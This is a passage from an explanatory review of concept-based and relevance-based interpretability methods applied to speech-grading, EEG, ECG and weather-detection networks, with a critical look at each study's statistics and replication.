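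| Concept | BERT: accuracy of the CAV | BERT: *B* | Whisper: accuracy of the CAV | Whisper: *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | 87.4% | 0.46 | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| First language Dutch | 65.6% | 0.52 | 88.5% | 0.96 |
| Female | 51.8% | 1.11 | 85.0% | 1.02 |

Proficiency raised the mark in both graders, as it should. Dutch raised it in BERT, but human examiners also gave Dutch speakers marks 0.82 higher on average, so this alone isn't evidence of unfairness. Whisper encoded gender and first language more clearly than BERT did, but its *B* stayed near 1, so Labroo and colleagues conclude that a network can encode a concept without using it.

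That principle is sound, but these numbers support it less well than they seem to. The accuracies were measured on the same 1,657 speakers used to train the classifiers, and the Whisper layer has more dimensions (2,048) than there are speakers, so the comparison needs new speakers. The cosine also depends on the size of the layer. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given gradient in 2,048 dimensions and about 0.22 in BERT's 20. Whisper's 0.96 for Dutch is therefore about twice as far from 1 as a random direction would typically be, while BERT's 1.11 for gender is well within the range expected by chance. It would be fairer to compare the results with CAVs trained on shuffled labels than with a fixed value of 1.

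The researchers also tried computing the CAVs from the strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features. The classifiers became more accurate, but most of the sensitivities moved towards 1. For Dutch in the late BERT layer, *B* rose from 0.52 to 0.92. The autoencoder is not trained to preserve the directions that affect the mark.

### Names for brain activity

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists have names for many of the patterns in what most people see as wavy lines. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied TCAV to BENDR, a model pretrained on unlabelled recordings. Despite the title, the version they tested keeps the convolutional layers but leaves out the transformer. They trained one copy to detect seizures (73% balanced accuracy) and another to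 tell whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist (83%).

The researchers obtained concepts in two ways. For events such as eye movements and the discharges typical of epilepsy, they used existing collections labelled by experts. For concepts without labels, they took about 70 hours of recordings from people at rest and used a model of the head to estimate activity in 23 areas on each side of the brain. They labelled each four-second window with the area whose activity in a given frequency band differed most from that recording's average. One such concept is "alpha activity in the right motor cortex", where alpha means 8 to 12 cycles per second.

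As a sanity check, they used the classes themselves as concepts. Left-fist recordings raised the left-fist output, and right-fist recordings lowered it. This check could have exposed a fault in the procedure, but passing it is little evidence that the method works for subtler concepts. Eye movement, which contaminates the signal, also lowered the left-fist output.

The anatomical results fit known physiology. The right side of the brain controls the left hand, and alpha activity in the right sensory and motor areas had a significant positive score at all five layers. The same areas on the left had negative or insignificant scores, and the primary visual cortex had no significant effect. For seizures, two kinds of epileptic discharge scored high at nearly every layer.

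Two details weaken the anatomical result a little. Madsen and colleagues selected windows by how far alpha activity deviated in either direction, so a positive score doesn't show whether the rise or the fall matters. They also chose this method because it brought out left-right differences in the same fist-movement data. That doesn't guarantee that the network responds to those differences, but a second data set would be a stricter test.

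### One heart monitor, trained five times

The electrocardiogram (ECG) seems to offer even better conditions. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, which makes the heartbeat irregular, in ten-second windows. Given one window with the disorder and one without, the network scored the one with the disorder higher about 98% of the time. Its output corresponds to a named disorder, and the database's annotations supplied three concepts that cardiologists understand: irregular timing, abnormal beats, and distance to a change of rhythm.

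All three concepts are more common or take different values during fibrillation, so a CAV might only separate fibrillation from normal rhythm. To control for this, the researchers rebuilt the CAVs using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine combinations of concept and layer kept their result. One changed sign, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained the network four more times from different random starts and repeated the controlled test. The table shows how many networks had a significant positive score, a significant negative score, or neither.

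| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 positive | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 neither | 3 positive, 2 neither |
| Abnormal beats | 5 positive | 3 positive, 2 negative | 4 positive, 1 neither |
| Distance to a rhythm change | 2 positive, 3 negative | 4 negative, 1 neither | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 neither |

Jennah and colleagues count three combinations as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. One of the three, distance to a rhythm change at the middle layer, was not significant in the first network, so only two qualify under their stated rule.

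A reversal doesn't prove that the first score was wrong, because a TCAV score describes one network and a retrained network may work differently. But the score for irregular timing also went from positive to negative and back across successive layers of the first network, and a good detector is unlikely to treat an irregular rhythm as evidence against fibrillation. Part of the reason may be that irregular timing is entangled with abnormal beats, which make the timing irregular. Wherever both concepts were significant in the same network and layer, their scores had the same sign. Comparing the two CAVs would show how much they overlap. Regression concept vectors might also suit these measurements better than the yes-or-no groups used here.

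### Cyclones, rivers and dry air

Some networks read grids of atmospheric data and mark which cells belong to a tropical cyclone or an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air. The classes have names, experts have drawn examples of them, and each input layer is a physical variable. *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers* (Radke, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) adapts LRP to two such networks and finds that both relied on plausible patterns. It also reports that the maps can't explain how the networks use shape, and that inputs close to zero after normalisation are a problem because LRP doesn't explain the contribution of constants.

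*Improving on the explanation of patterns learned by artificial neural networks* (Radke, Baehr and Rautenhaus, 2026) uses concept relevance propagation, a method from Achtibat and colleagues. The method sends relevance back through selected channels, so that each map corresponds to one pattern the network has learned, which a person then interprets. For atmospheric rivers, the maps highlighted the expected bands of moisture and strong winds, but also the surrounding dry air, which earlier explanations had missed. A meteorologist could recognise the dry air without anyone having proposed it as a concept beforehand, because the map was overlaid on a humidity field. Moistening the surrounding air in the input and rerunning the network would test whether the detection depends on its dryness.

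A method can fail to find a concept even when the concept has a clear name and expert labels. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) searched a sparse autoencoder's directions for ones that matched known weather events. It found matches for cyclones and atmospheric rivers but not for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure system obstructs the usual movement of weather. The best match for blocking had an F1 score of 0.1 out of 1, a measure that is lowered by both missed events and false alarms.

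### Does the type of data matter?

| Task | Change to the method | What it supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging photographs | Explain the detail in one patch, starting from a blurred copy | A meaningful output and baseline | Spread of the scores correlated with image quality above 0.8 |
| Estimating age | Explain the difference from a chosen age | A meaningful reference, in years | The eye area mattered most for an age above 80 |
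| Predicting molecular energy | Retrain with a nonzero reference | A meaningful reference, in units of energy | Bonds stood out, but in a different network |
| Forecasting a storm | Start from the activations in one region | A reason to choose part of the output | Relevance followed the fronts |
| Detecting tumours | Fit measurements by regression | Examples of continuous concepts | Texture worked, but the Euler coefficient failed |
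| Marking speech | Compare the CAV with the gradient of the mark | A concept score without classes | Proficiency raised the mark |
| Classifying EEGs | Use expert labels and estimated brain areas | Concepts in a signal most people can't read | The motor areas behaved as expected at all five layers |
| Detecting fibrillation | Use annotations, control for the diagnosis and retrain | Concepts and a check on their stability | 2 of 9 results replicated under the stated rule |
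| Marking cyclones and rivers | Separate the relevance by learned pattern | Patterns that experts can interpret | Revealed the role of dry air |

The type of data predicts these results poorly. The methods needed a new output and baseline for the task of enlarging photographs, which people read easily, but gave sensible results on EEGs, which most people can't read. The molecule allows a more direct comparison because the data and the type of network stayed the same, and a better reference made the bonds easier to see, though the reservation about retraining still applies.

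Having named quantities explains less of the methods' success than the hypothesis predicts. The heart study had named quantities, a named output and a good classifier, but most of its results didn't replicate. In the tissue study, contrast and the Euler coefficient were both well-defined measurements of the same nuclei, but only contrast gave a usable direction. Blocking also had a name and labels. A name lets people interpret a result, but the network still has to represent the quantity in a form that the method can find. As with dry air, experts who understand the input can sometimes name the concept afterwards.

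Nine tasks are too few to settle the matter, especially since researchers are more likely to publish an adaptation that worked and each group measured success differently. The heart study looks worse than the others partly because Jennah and colleagues retrained their network and checked whether each result recurred. Some of the cleaner findings in the table might not recur if tested the same way.
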